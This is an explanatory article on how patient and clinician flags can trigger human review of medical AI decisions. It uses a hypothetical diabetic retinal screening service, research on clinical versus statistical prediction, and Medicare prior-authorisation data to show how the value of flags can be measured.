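# Patient and clinician flags as triggers for human review of medical AI decisions

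## What a flag is, and how it differs from an override, an appeal and the system's own escalation

Some health services let an artificial intelligence (AI) system read a medical test and issue the result without a doctor. Others use AI to advise clinicians or to sort requests for treatment. If a qualified person had to check every output, much of the saving from automation would disappear, so designers look for ways to have humans review only selected cases. One way is to have a doctor review a case when a patient or clinician flags it, meaning that they express doubt about the AI's output.

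For example, an imaginary eye-screening service photographs the retinas of 10,000 people with diabetes a year. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and can cause blindness if the damage isn't found in time. An AI system grades the photographs and either tells the patient to see an eye specialist or reports no sign of disease and tells them to come back in twelve months. A doctor looks at the photographs only if someone asks.

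A 62-year-old patient receives the all-clear on her phone. Eight years ago, a surgeon at another hospital repaired a detached retina in her left eye. The AI had only her photographs, and nobody at the screening visit asked about operations. She doubts that the software can grade an eye like hers, so she presses a button to ask for a doctor and types one line about the surgery. Her request joins a queue. Two days later, an ophthalmologist opens the photographs, reads her line and sends for the surgical notes. He can let the result stand, replace it with a referral, or call her in for an examination.

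The AI half of this service already exists. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. "Autonomous" means that no physician reviews the images at the point of care; the software selects patients for referral, and a specialist makes the final diagnosis. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports a trial in young people with diabetes in which the system made its diagnosis with no human oversight. In the pivotal trials, with 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.2% of those with disease and 90.7% of those without, so it missed about one in eight patients with disease.

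The maker also limits who should have the test. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* rules out anyone with a history of retinal surgery, and anyone who reports blurred vision, floaters or vision loss that glasses cannot correct. Under those rules, the woman with the repaired retina should never have received an AI result. But the surgery rule protects her only if the clinic asks about past operations or finds hers in her records, or if she mentions it herself.

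### Flag, self-flag and human review

A flag is a signal from a person that an AI decision in a particular case may be wrong or unsuitable and that a human should review it. The person doesn't need to know the right answer. The woman in the example cannot read a retinal photograph, and she does not claim to know what hers shows. A flag can also be reasonable even if the AI's decision was correct. The ophthalmologist may agree with the AI's grade, but the woman will still have been right that the software was unsuitable for her eye.

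A self-flag is a flag that a patient, or a relative acting for the patient, raises about the patient's case. For example, a daughter raises a self-flag if she rings the service about a result on behalf of her father, who has dementia. A call from his family doctor about the same result is a flag but not a self-flag, and the doctor may know quite different things about him than his daughter does.

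Human review is a fresh look at the case by a qualified person who has the authority to change the decision. A call-centre nurse who reads the result aloud and reassures the patient has not reviewed the case. Nor has an ophthalmologist who has that authority but only glances at the AI's grade and signs beneath it. Liu and Liu (2026) say in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* that institutions should specify who reviews, when, with what information, with how much room for independent judgment and with what power to reverse the decision. Otherwise, they argue, a human checkpoint can satisfy the procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence largely unchanged. Similarly, Yu (2026) writes in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* that clinicians need enough information and opportunity to understand an AI-mediated decision, and the means to alter, suspend or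 reverse its consequences.

### Acts that resemble a flag

Several acts besides flagging bring a human into an AI-run service or keep the AI out of it. Published work does not always use separate terms for these acts, so the table gives each term a single meaning.

| Act | Who acts, and when | Example from the retinal service |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Anyone who knows something of the case, once the AI has produced an output | A technician thinks the left photograph is too blurred to grade and asks for a doctor |
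| Self-flag | The patient, or a relative acting for the patient, at the same point | The woman with the repaired retina asks for a doctor |
| Opt-out | The patient, before the AI runs | A man at the front desk asks for a doctor to read his photographs from the start |
| Override | A clinician, alone and on the spot | An ophthalmologist replaces the all-clear with a referral and moves on |
| Appeal | A person whom a decision affects, under a formal procedure | A patient files an objection after the service refuses her a specialist appointment |
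| Complaint or incident report | Patient or staff, usually after the event | A man who has lost sight writes to the clinic's safety office |
| AI escalation | The AI system, under a rule or because of its own uncertainty | The software cannot grade a dark photograph and passes it to a doctor |

An opt-out happens before the AI has produced an output, so it can't indicate whether an output is wrong. The man at the desk may distrust software in general, or prefer a doctor. Participants in the focus groups for *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* wanted to be able to decline an AI tool and also to dispute or correct its recommendation if they believed it was wrong. A service that lets patients opt out may still give them no way to dispute a recommendation. Liu and Liu point out that a patient may decline an AI tool during a consultation and still be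 in a referral queue that AI manages. The same fact can, however, prompt either an opt-out or a flag. If the clinic had asked the woman about operations when she arrived, she could have gone straight to a doctor, and there would have been no AI result to flag.

An override lets the person who doubts the AI's decision act on that doubt directly. This is quick, but it settles the case without anyone checking who was right, so an override can't simply be counted as an AI error. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which generative AI extracted quality measures from hospital records. In nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the human abstractors, the human had made the mistake. A flag also shows only disagreement, but it sends the case to someone who can check whether the AI was wrong.

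A flag is harder to distinguish from an appeal. *How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) proposes a "human-on-appeal" design, in which a person steps in only after the AI has decided and only on request. Patients, relatives, personal doctors and insurers can all make the request, and the paper uses "appeal" for nearly all of this. In the narrower sense used in the table, an appeal is a challenge under rules that fix who may bring it, at what stage and before which body, whereas a flag can be one line typed into a phone.

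Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, separates informal requests for review from formal appeals. Since January 2026, private companies in its WISeR model have used AI and similar technology to judge in advance whether selected treatments in six states meet the rules for payment. *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, allows the doctor or supplier to resubmit a refused request any number of times. Each time, they may ask for a peer-to-peer review, in which one clinician discusses the case with another. These steps are not part of the formal appeals process, which opens only if the provider submits a claim for payment and the Medicare contractor denies it. Resubmission with a request for peer-to-peer review works much like a clinician's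 flag, since it is a request for another look before the dispute becomes a legal one.

A complaint or incident report is usually about something that has already happened. It goes to whoever answers for the service, and the sender may want an explanation or a change of practice more than a new decision on the case. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* proposes a route for clinicians and patients to report suspected errors and, as a separate measure, recording errors and near misses in the hospital's incident system. It gives no evidence that either measure reduces harm. One message can be both a complaint and a flag, as when a patient writes "your machine got my eye wrong, and please have someone check it". The clinic should not let the slower complaint process delay the review.

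An AI system can escalate a case without a person doubting its output. When LumineticsCore returns no result, Digital Diagnostics instructs the clinic to retest the patient immediately or refer them to an eye-care provider. Other systems escalate when a case meets a preset rule. Poursoltan and colleagues mention models that use conformal prediction, a statistical method for expressing how uncertain a prediction is, and can return "I don't know" when their training data represent a case too poorly. A service can use both system escalation and human flags. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study in European regulation, describes prostate-scan software that sends uncertain inputs to manual review. The software's users should also pass a case to a radiologist and record why if they see a poor image or an output that does not fit the scan.

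Escalation rules and patient flags miss different errors. An escalation rule can respond only to something the system registers. If the woman's photographs are sharp and her old surgery left no mark that the software recognises, no rule is triggered and she gets a confident all-clear. She can still flag that result, but a patient whose result is just as wrong and who has no reason to doubt it will not flag it.

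### Who is placed to raise a flag

Who can flag depends on what the AI is allowed to do, which the word "autonomous" doesn't reliably indicate. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, a taxonomy for billing codes revised in May 2026, sorts medical software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. Assistive software presents data for a physician to interpret. Augmentative software computes something new, such as a risk score, but draws no conclusion. Autonomous software interprets the data itself and is divided into levels by how much chance a physician has to stop it. At Level I, a physician must accept or reject the software's recommendation before it takes effect. Level II software must leave a reasonable opportunity to block an action before it happens, and Level III software acts and continues unless a physician intervenes.

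The patient has no role at any of these levels of the taxonomy. That is unsurprising in a document about billing, but the omission is more widespread. Poursoltan and colleagues, for example, define the "human" in "human-in-the-loop" as health system staff, not patients. A service that copies these schemes will have a way for doctors to raise doubts but may have none for patients.

Three settings matter for flags. In the first, the AI decides alone, as in the retinal service or Utah's programme for AI prescription refills, and no clinician has judged the case when the result goes out. The patient is then the obvious person to flag the result, along with relatives, the technician who took the photographs and the family doctor who receives a copy, but only the patient is certain to be there in every case.

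When an AI advises a clinician, the clinician sees the output first and can usually override it. Flags come from people who doubt the output but lack the skill or authority to resolve the doubt, such as a nurse who thinks a risk score is too low or a user of the prostate software who is not a radiologist. Patients are badly placed to raise flags because they may not know that an AI was used. Yu therefore pairs the right to contest what an AI does in one's care with a right to know what it does.

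In the remaining setting, where AI sorts insurance or treatment requests, the provider has most of the means to object. In WISeR, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a licensed clinician must review every refusal, so a flag challenges a decision that one human has already confirmed. The provider can resubmit the request. Patients keep their formal appeal rights, but CMS directs those with questions about a decision to their provider. The participating companies earn a share of the savings from refusals, and they lose that payment if a resubmission or an appeal overturns the refusal. CMS intends this to discourage careless refusals, and it may, but it also gives a company a reason to defend the refusals it has already made.

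CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes one patient's experience. Bill Curry, 65, raises cattle in rural Oklahoma and drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for spinal injections to treat back pain. On one such trip in February, he learned that he now needed preapproval. He got the injection about a month later, after ten hours of driving in total. Curry can report how his back feels and how earlier injections worked, but under CMS's arrangement his clinic is responsible for making and resubmitting the request.

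### One wrong result, or a system that has gone wrong

A case-level error is a wrong AI output for one patient. A system-level failure is a fault or drift that makes the AI wrong for many. If the retinal AI misreads one unusual eye, a doctor can resolve the error by correcting that result. But if a clinic replaces its camera and the new one renders reds slightly differently, the AI may miss disease in patient after patient, and correcting one result leaves the fault in place. Because of this risk, Digital Diagnostics restricts LumineticsCore to a single camera model. Such failures can occur without any change to the software. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that a model's behaviour can change because the patients, the devices, the coding systems or the data that feed it have changed.

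Some system-level failures can't be seen in any single case. Cohen and colleagues describe a hospital algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's need. Black patients in the data had cost less to treat, so the algorithm recommended fewer resources for them than for equally ill white patients. A reviewer looking at one file would see a low score and perhaps a plausible reason for it, but could see the pattern across several hundred contested files. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest consolidating separate cases at the appeal stage, as US courts sometimes do. Liu and Liu likewise treat rising complaints and repeated overrides as warning signals that should prompt a review of the deployment, though not as measurements of how serious the problem is.

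A flag can therefore get one patient's result checked or expose a fault that affects many patients, and it can do either without the other. If twenty patients flag their results after the camera change, the ophthalmologist may answer each one correctly while nobody notices that all twenty came from the same clinic. A single flag may also be wrong about the patient's eye and still lead a technician to the badly set camera.

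Anyone who runs such a service faces two questions. The first is whether flags identify errors. That depends on whether the AI is wrong more often in flagged cases than in unflagged ones, and on how many of its errors nobody flags. The second is what should happen after a flag. The retinal service could answer the woman with a full review, a new photograph or a phone call. It also has to decide whether, apart from any legal right, she is owed an answer even if patients who doubt their results are usually mistaken. When Cohen and colleagues made their proposal in 2023, they found hardly any direct evidence comparing one way of bringing humans into AI decisions with another.

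## What patients and clinicians can know that the AI does not

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema on a given evening. Suppose the formula is right more often than anyone who knows him. Tonight it gives a 90% chance that he will go, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. She should predict that he won't go, even if she is the worse forecaster on every other evening, because a broken leg makes the trip very unlikely. The formula's designers could hardly have included broken legs, which are too rare for their effect to show up in records of past cinema visits. In the same way, a patient or nurse who knows something a medical AI does not can catch its error, even if the AI is more accurate overall.

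People also see exceptions where there are none. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Meehl and his fellow psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust looked at what happens when clinicians see a formula's prediction and may depart from it. The clinicians departed from it too often, and more of their changes were wrong than right.

Suppose the cinema formula is right nine times in ten. An observer overrules it on two evenings because the man's leg is in plaster, and on twenty because he looks tired. If looking tired has no bearing on whether he goes out, the formula was right on about eighteen of those twenty evenings, so the observer has corrected about four errors and made about eighteen new ones. A mistaken flag is less dangerous than a mistaken override because it takes up the reviewer's time but harms the patient only if the review causes a damaging delay or the reviewer changes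 a correct result.

Later evidence supports the formulas. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) pooled 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and found statistical methods somewhat more accurate, by 13% in the most stringent set of studies. With an average advantage of that size, practitioners could still have made the better prediction in many cases, but we can't tell from the average whether they could have identified those cases.

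### Four kinds of knowledge

Four kinds of knowledge can justify a flag: a fact missing from the AI's input, a fact that puts the patient outside the population the developers tested the system on, a sign that the input is faulty, and a pattern of errors across patients.

A patient may know a relevant fact that the AI lacks. Emergency doctors use a points system called the Glasgow-Blatchford score to estimate whether a patient with bleeding in the gut will need hospital treatment. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) points out that the score ignores blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. If the patient has had little contact with the health system, her electronic record may not mention the drug either. But she knows that she takes it, and a doctor can find out by asking. The reviewer then also knows that the score is likely to be too low.

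The woman's retinal repair is a different kind of fact because it means the developers' accuracy figures don't cover eyes like hers. It doesn't show whether the AI's all-clear is right or wrong.

*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* describes dataset shift as a mismatch between the people whose data built a system and the people on whom clinics use it. This usually lowers accuracy. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, of which 81% did worse on data from elsewhere. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The drop was steeper in a 2019 skin-image competition described in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*. The best algorithm's share of correct answers, averaged across diagnoses, was 82.0% on familiar images and 58.8% on a set that better reflected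 the variety of clinical practice. It had particular trouble with diagnoses absent from its training data. Belonging to a group that the tests left out is therefore a good reason to ask for a check, but only weak evidence that a particular result is wrong.

Signs of a faulty input are often easier to act on, because the clinic only needs to take the photograph again. A technician may notice that a photograph is blurred. A patient may remember blinking at the flash, or realise that the technician photographed the same eye twice. The software may not detect any of this. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* warns that a system that cannot recognise an unfamiliar input may give a confident answer when it would be safer to pass the case on.

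Only someone who sees many patients can notice a pattern in an AI system's errors. At Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam, researchers deployed a system that detects abnormal chest X-rays. Its F1 score, which combines the share of abnormal scans it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 0.831 in the training setting to 0.653 at the hospital. Many of the scans it missed showed rib or collarbone fractures, probably because only 0.46% of the training images had that label, according to *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs*. A radiologist who had seen the system miss three broken collarbones would have good reason to flag its next all-clear for someone who had fallen off a motorbike, but the patient could not know about the earlier misses. In this case, researchers found the pattern by examining the misses together, and experiments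 are needed to test whether working clinicians notice when a system is failing.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes a larger change. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an AI alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, because it was producing spurious alarms. The pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Finlayson and colleagues want clinicians to watch for such shifts while their hospital's AI governance team provides technical oversight.

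Software can do some of this watching. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* reports a simulation on past retinal photographs in which statistical tools detected clinically relevant shifts. It recommends further testing on shifts from real deployments before manufacturers rely on the tools. Such a tool might detect the change to the retinal service's new camera, but it would have no information about one woman's old operation.

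### Errors that nobody at the bedside can see

Suppose the retinal AI misses a few pinpoint haemorrhages in a sharp photograph. The patient's sight is normal, as it often is early in the disease, and his history contains nothing unusual. The technician sees that the photograph is clear. A specialist might find the haemorrhages, but nobody has a reason to ask one to look.

Other errors have causes that a nurse or patient could not recognise even if they looked. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, note that an imperceptibly small change to the input can flip an algorithm's prediction. Adding one example to the training data can, in some cases, change its predictions completely.

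Chance causes further errors when an AI predicts an event instead of reading an image. Two patients with the same kind of ulcer may go home on the same day, and only one may bleed again. Cen and Raghavan call this irreducible uncertainty aleatoric and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. A flag can help with epistemic uncertainty by supplying a missing fact, but it can't help with a future event that nothing yet determines. Flags won't reveal the haemorrhages unless someone happens to have a doubt, so specialists would also have to read some unflagged photographs to find them.

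### A test for private information

A doctor can be less accurate than an algorithm and still have information that the algorithm lacks. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome that depends on two things, X and U. The algorithm has access only to X but uses it precisely. The doctor observes both but registers only whether each is high or low. The algorithm may well be more accurate, so comparing accuracy would miss the information about U in the doctor's judgement, which no algorithm restricted to X could supply.

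Their test asks whether, among patients whose recorded data are the same, the human judgement still predicts the outcome. Write X for the recorded data, Y for the outcome and Ŷ for the doctor's judgement. The hypothesis that the doctor adds nothing is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

which means that, once X is known, Ŷ carries no further information about Y. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pair up patients whose recorded data are identical, or as close as possible.
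2. Count the errors in the doctors' actual decisions across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the two patients' decisions. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times and work out how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

If the doctors know nothing beyond the recorded data, luck determines which of two patients with the same data they admit, so decisions shuffled between such patients should do about as well as the real ones. If the shuffled decisions almost never do as well, the doctors are using something outside the recorded data.

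Alur and colleagues ran the test on 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding at three hospitals in one US health system. The recorded data were the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which include blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and liver disease. The researchers treated admission as a prediction of an adverse outcome, meaning urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of going home. By that standard, simple cut-offs on the score made more correct decisions than the doctors did:

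| Who or what decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with an adverse outcome who were admitted | Patients without one who went home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors nevertheless passed the test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the two decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. In the other 956, swapping would have made no difference, because the doctors had treated both patients alike or the patients had the same outcome. The chance of doing this well by luck was below one in a thousand. The doctors could distinguish between some patients whom any algorithm limited to those nine inputs must treat alike.

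This is strong evidence that private information exists, but it comes from few pairs, and the test does not identify what the doctors knew. They might have known about the blood thinners or noticed how a patient looked. An AI that read the whole medical record might have had some of the same information. Admission could also have influenced the outcome, since doctors can treat a bleed urgently only in someone who is in hospital. This problem is reduced because a separate specialist usually decided on the treatment, and because the researchers counted patients who went home and came back.

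The same method could test flags. A researcher would pair each patient who flagged an AI result with one who had the same result and similar recorded data but did not flag it, then have specialists check both results. If the AI was wrong more often for the patients who flagged, their flags carried information that the records lacked.

### Which patients to leave to the doctor

Knowing that doctors add something on average doesn't tell a hospital which patients need them. In the data on bleeding, 2,893 patients fell into 669 groups with identical inputs, and most groups had only a handful of members, too few to judge one by one. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, therefore form larger groups of patients who are not identical but whom no algorithm of a chosen type can usefully tell apart. Formally, a group S qualifies if every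 algorithm f of that type satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α,

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together, and α is a small tolerance. Inside such a group the algorithms have almost nothing left to offer, so any clear link between the doctor's judgement and the outcome is new information.

Using ordinary regression to fit a straight line that predicts the outcome Y from the doctor's judgement Ŷ lowers the average squared error by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² / Var(Ŷ). A judgement between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼, so the reduction is at least 4·Cov(Y, Ŷ)². The guaranteed gain over the best algorithm of the chosen type is that amount minus 2α. If the covariance is zero, the fitted line is flat and the doctor's judgement doesn't affect the prediction.

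When the chosen algorithms were simple decision trees, the patients fell into seven groups. For each group, a hospital could admit everyone, send everyone home or leave the decision to the doctor. One policy left a single group to the doctors and automated 86% of decisions. In a test on 724 other patients, it admitted 53.6% of those who had no adverse outcome, compared with 77.0% under the doctors. But it admitted only 97.4% of those who had an adverse outcome, compared with 99.7% under the doctors. Guidelines call for at least 99%, and Alur and colleagues caution that the policy may be inappropriate for real triage. Using the doctors' judgement in all seven groups did not significantly reduce the average error.

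In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) found that human judgement could improve algorithms' predictions for nearly 30% of patients in an X-ray classification task, and that these patients could be identified in advance. Human judgement also added substantial value in cases where several models agreed. A service that called in a doctor only when its models disagreed would miss those cases.

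Hospitals still need flags even if they choose in advance which groups of patients get human review. A hospital might sensibly automate decisions for a group in which doctors usually add nothing, but a patient in that group might be taking a blood thinner that nobody recorded.

### A right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan observe that every rule learned from data fails some people, and that usually nobody can say in advance whom. If the designers knew who the exceptions were, they could correct the rule. High accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because accuracy is an average and the decision concerns one person. They conclude that a decision-maker should not presume that the rule suits that person. Before imposing a harmful decision, the decision-maker must take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and must take more care when the possible harm is greater.

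"The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule" asks decision-makers to consider harm, individualisation and uncertainty before applying such a rule to someone. Individualisation is how much relevant information about the person the rule takes into account. More detail can reduce uncertainty, but it can also increase it when a rule compares a patient with similar past patients, because each added detail leaves fewer people who match. Some chance remains however much detail the rule uses, so a decision that could do serious harm may need more certainty than any rule can offer.

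A rule can violate this right even when its decision is correct. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a rule that flips a coin. Such a rule will be right about some people, but a court still shouldn't use it to sentence them. A carefully chosen rule can also make a mistake without violating anyone's right. To challenge a decision under the procedure that Cen and Raghavan sketch, a person must show that the decision-maker neglected harm, individualisation or uncertainty, and not merely claim to be an exception. The decision-maker may reply that a different decision would have taken significant resources or harmed others disproportionately. The person may then propose a better way of deciding that avoids those problems.

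The argument fits bail or lending more easily than medicine. Refusing bail harms the defendant, so a cautious judge would lean towards granting it. In eye screening, a false all-clear can lead to a patient losing their sight, while a needless referral means a day off work and uses an appointment that someone else may need. A clinic would have to weigh both harms, and would probably demand more certainty before giving an all-clear than before making a referral.

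Two hard cases show how far the right extends. In one, a woman with diabetes also has a rare muscle disease that doesn't affect the retina. She has spent years explaining her illness to doctors who had never heard of it. Her sense of being different from other patients, which researchers call perceived uniqueness, makes her sure that software will misjudge her. The AI grades her retinal photographs correctly. She isn't an exception for this task, and a specialist who knows the disease can briefly tell her so. But if nobody at the clinic had considered whether the disease affects the retina, the clinic could have violated her right even though the grade was correct.

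The AI may miss disease in a 58-year-old man with diabetes even if his photographs are sharp, he has never had eye surgery, and the training data contain thousands of patients like him. Cen and Raghavan stress that people who are well represented in the training data can also be exceptions, because a model may be too simple to capture a pattern or the input may lack the one fact that distinguishes a patient from others with similar data. This man has no reason to suspect that he is an exception, so a right to contest the result is of little use to him. The clinic's duty to justify the system before using it gives him some protection, but it may not be enough. A clinic might reasonably accept LumineticsCore's miss rate of about one in eight for a test that it repeats every year, and it would then have respected his right to be an exception even though his disease was missed.

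Having a rare condition is therefore a poor guide to who should flag an AI decision. A form that asked patients whether they were unusual would identify the woman but miss the man. Questions about eye operations and recent changes in vision would make better use of what patients know, although they would miss him too.

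## How to measure whether flags find the AI's errors

Suppose the imaginary retinal service has finished its first year. It has issued 10,000 AI results, and some patients have asked for a doctor to look at theirs. Three figures describe how well those requests picked out the AI's errors:

- The sensitivity of flags is the share of the AI's errors that people flag.
- The false-flag rate is the share of the AI's correct decisions that people flag.
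- The predictive value of a flag is the share of flagged cases in which the AI was in fact wrong.

A high predictive value doesn't imply a high sensitivity. If only one patient flags her result all year, and the AI did misread her photographs, the predictive value is 100%, even though hundreds of other patients may have wrong results that they never questioned. If all 10,000 patients flag their results, the sensitivity is 100%, but a doctor has to read every photograph, so the AI saves no work.

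### The arithmetic of flags

Suppose an AI makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, an error rate of 5%, and patients flag 30% of the wrong results and 5% of the correct ones. They would flag 150 of the errors and 475 of the 9,500 correct results. Of these 625 flags, 150, or 24%, identify errors. The other 350 errors are not flagged.

The general formula is

PV = s·p / (s·p + f·(1−p)),

where PV is the predictive value, p is the AI's error rate, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-flag rate. The top of the fraction is the share of all cases that are both wrong and flagged, here 1.5%. The bottom is the share of all cases with a flag, here 6.25%.

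The table shows how the result changes with the error rate and the false-flag rate. Sensitivity is 30% throughout.

| AI's error rate | False-flag rate | Flags | Errors flagged | Predictive value | Errors not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 625 | 150 | 24% | 350 |
| 5% | 20% | 2,050 | 150 | 7.3% | 350 |
| 5% | 30% | 3,000 | 150 | 5% | 350 |
| 1% | 5% | 525 | 30 | 5.7% | 70 |

The false-flag rate matters so much because correct results far outnumber wrong ones. If a news story about medical AI frightens patients into flagging 20% of correct results, the doctors have more than three times as many photographs to read but find no more errors. At a false-flag rate of 30%, patients flag correct results as often as wrong ones. The predictive value is then 5%, the same as the AI's error rate, so a flagged result is no more likely to be wrong than an unflagged one.

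In the last row, the service has bought a better AI, which is wrong in only 1% of cases. The patients are as good as before at telling wrong results from correct ones, but the predictive value of their flags has dropped from 24% to under 6% because there are fewer errors to find. Another way to write the formula separates the patients' contribution from the AI's:

PV / (1−PV) = (s/f) · p / (1−p).

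The left side is the odds that a flagged result is wrong, and p / (1−p) is the odds that any result is wrong. A flag multiplies those odds by s/f, which is six with either AI, so the patients' judgement hasn't changed. A manager who looked only at predictive value might think it had become worse after the upgrade and remove the flag button. The extra review work might still be a reason to remove it, since the doctors now read about 18 flagged cases for each error they find, compared with about four before.

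In practice, s and f may change. A new AI might stop making the errors that patients used to notice but keep making the ones that nobody could see, and sensitivity would then fall too. A service that changes its software has to measure both rates again.

### What a flag adds

Since 5% of the results are wrong, a doctor who reads 625 photographs chosen at random will find about 31 errors. The 625 photographs that patients flagged contained 150 errors, about 119 more than the doctor would have found by random review.

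Without this comparison, a useless flag can look valuable. In the table row with 3,000 flags, 3,000 random checks would have found about 150 errors, as many as the flags did. Yet the service could truthfully report that it corrected 150 results after patients raised doubts, and some of those corrections might have saved a patient's sight.

Random checking is a low standard if the AI also produces an uncertainty score, an estimate of how likely its result is to be wrong. The service could then use AI escalation for the least certain results. If the 625 least certain results include 200 of the AI's 500 errors, escalation finds more errors than the flags do for the same amount of reading. The flags may still be useful if they find different errors.

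Two hypothetical clinics both use this escalation list, and each receives 625 flags from patients, 150 of which identify real errors. At Northside, most flags come from people who blinked or saw that their photograph was blurred. The software also detects the blur, so 300 of the flagged cases are already on the list, including 130 of the errors. The doctors read the other 325 and find 20 more errors. At Southside, most flags come from people who have had eye operations that the software has no data on. Only 60 of the flagged cases are already on the list, including 30 of the errors. The doctors read the other 565 and find 120 more errors.

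The two clinics have the same sensitivity, false-flag rate and predictive value, but Southside's flags catch six times as many errors that escalation misses, because its patients have private information. Northside might do better with a longer escalation list. If the next 325 least certain results contain 35 errors, its doctors would find more errors by reading those results than by reading the remaining flags.

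### The errors that nobody checks

So far the example has assumed that someone knows which of the 10,000 results are wrong. A real service knows only what its doctors have reviewed. If they review flagged cases and nothing else, they learn that 150 of the 625 flagged results were wrong, and they can calculate the predictive value correctly. They don't know about the other 350 errors. If they treat every unflagged result as correct, most of their other figures will be badly wrong:

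| | Calculated from flagged cases only | True value |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate | 1.5% | 5% |
| Sensitivity of flags | 100% | 30% |
| False-flag rate | 4.8% | 5% |
| Predictive value | 24% | 24% |

If reviewers check only the decisions that people flag, the AI looks better when fewer people flag its decisions. Statisticians call this verification bias. If the service moved the flag button to a page that nobody visits, its records would show no errors.

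Doctors can fix this by also checking a random sample of unflagged cases. Of the 9,375 unflagged cases, 3.7% are wrong, so a sample of 1,000 should contain about 37 errors. Scaling up to all 9,375, we would estimate about 347 errors, close to the true 350. The estimated sensitivity is then 150 / (150 + 347), or about 30%.

The sample has to be fairly large. With 1,000 cases, chance alone could put the estimated sensitivity between about 25% and 39%. With 100 cases, the doctors should expect to find three or four errors, but they might well find one, which would give an estimate of 61%, or seven, which would give 19%. An AI that makes fewer errors requires an even larger sample. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, even 1,000 unflagged results would contain only about seven errors.

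The doctors must also judge both groups the same way. A doctor who knows that a patient has flagged a result may look harder at the photograph. The doctor may also have a note from the patient, about an old operation for example, that helps in finding the error. If patients in the random sample have had no chance to mention such things, the doctor will miss some of their errors and the flags will seem more sensitive than they are. The service could avoid this by asking everyone whose case it checks the same questions about their eyes, and by not telling the doctor who flagged.

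### Appeals against Medicare Advantage denials

Insurance appeals in the United States raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Nearly all members of Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, need the insurer's advance approval (prior authorisation) for at least some services. If the insurer denies a request, the patient or provider can appeal. An appeal, like a flag, marks a decision as possibly wrong, and the share of appeals that succeed corresponds to the predictive value of a flag.

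KFF, a health policy research organisation, published the latest full counts in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), using data that insurers reported to CMS. Insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or providers appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials. These figures cover all denials, whether or not AI was involved.

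In round numbers, there were about 470,000 appeals, of which 380,000 succeeded and 90,000 failed. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million denials. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, v the share of those appeals that succeed, and u the share of unappealed denials that would have been overturned on appeal. The share of all denials that an appeal would overturn is then

a·v + (1−a)·u.

The counts give a and v but not u. The 80.7% success rate is therefore compatible with any total from about 9%, if every unappealed denial would have been upheld (u = 0), to about 98%, if every one would have been overturned (u = 1).

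We also can't tell from these counts what share of wrong denials appeals catch. Assuming every overturned denial was wrong, appeals caught nearly half of the wrong denials if 20% of all denials were wrong, but only about one in nine if 80% were. This calculation leaves out mistaken approvals, because a patient who gets the treatment has no reason to appeal.

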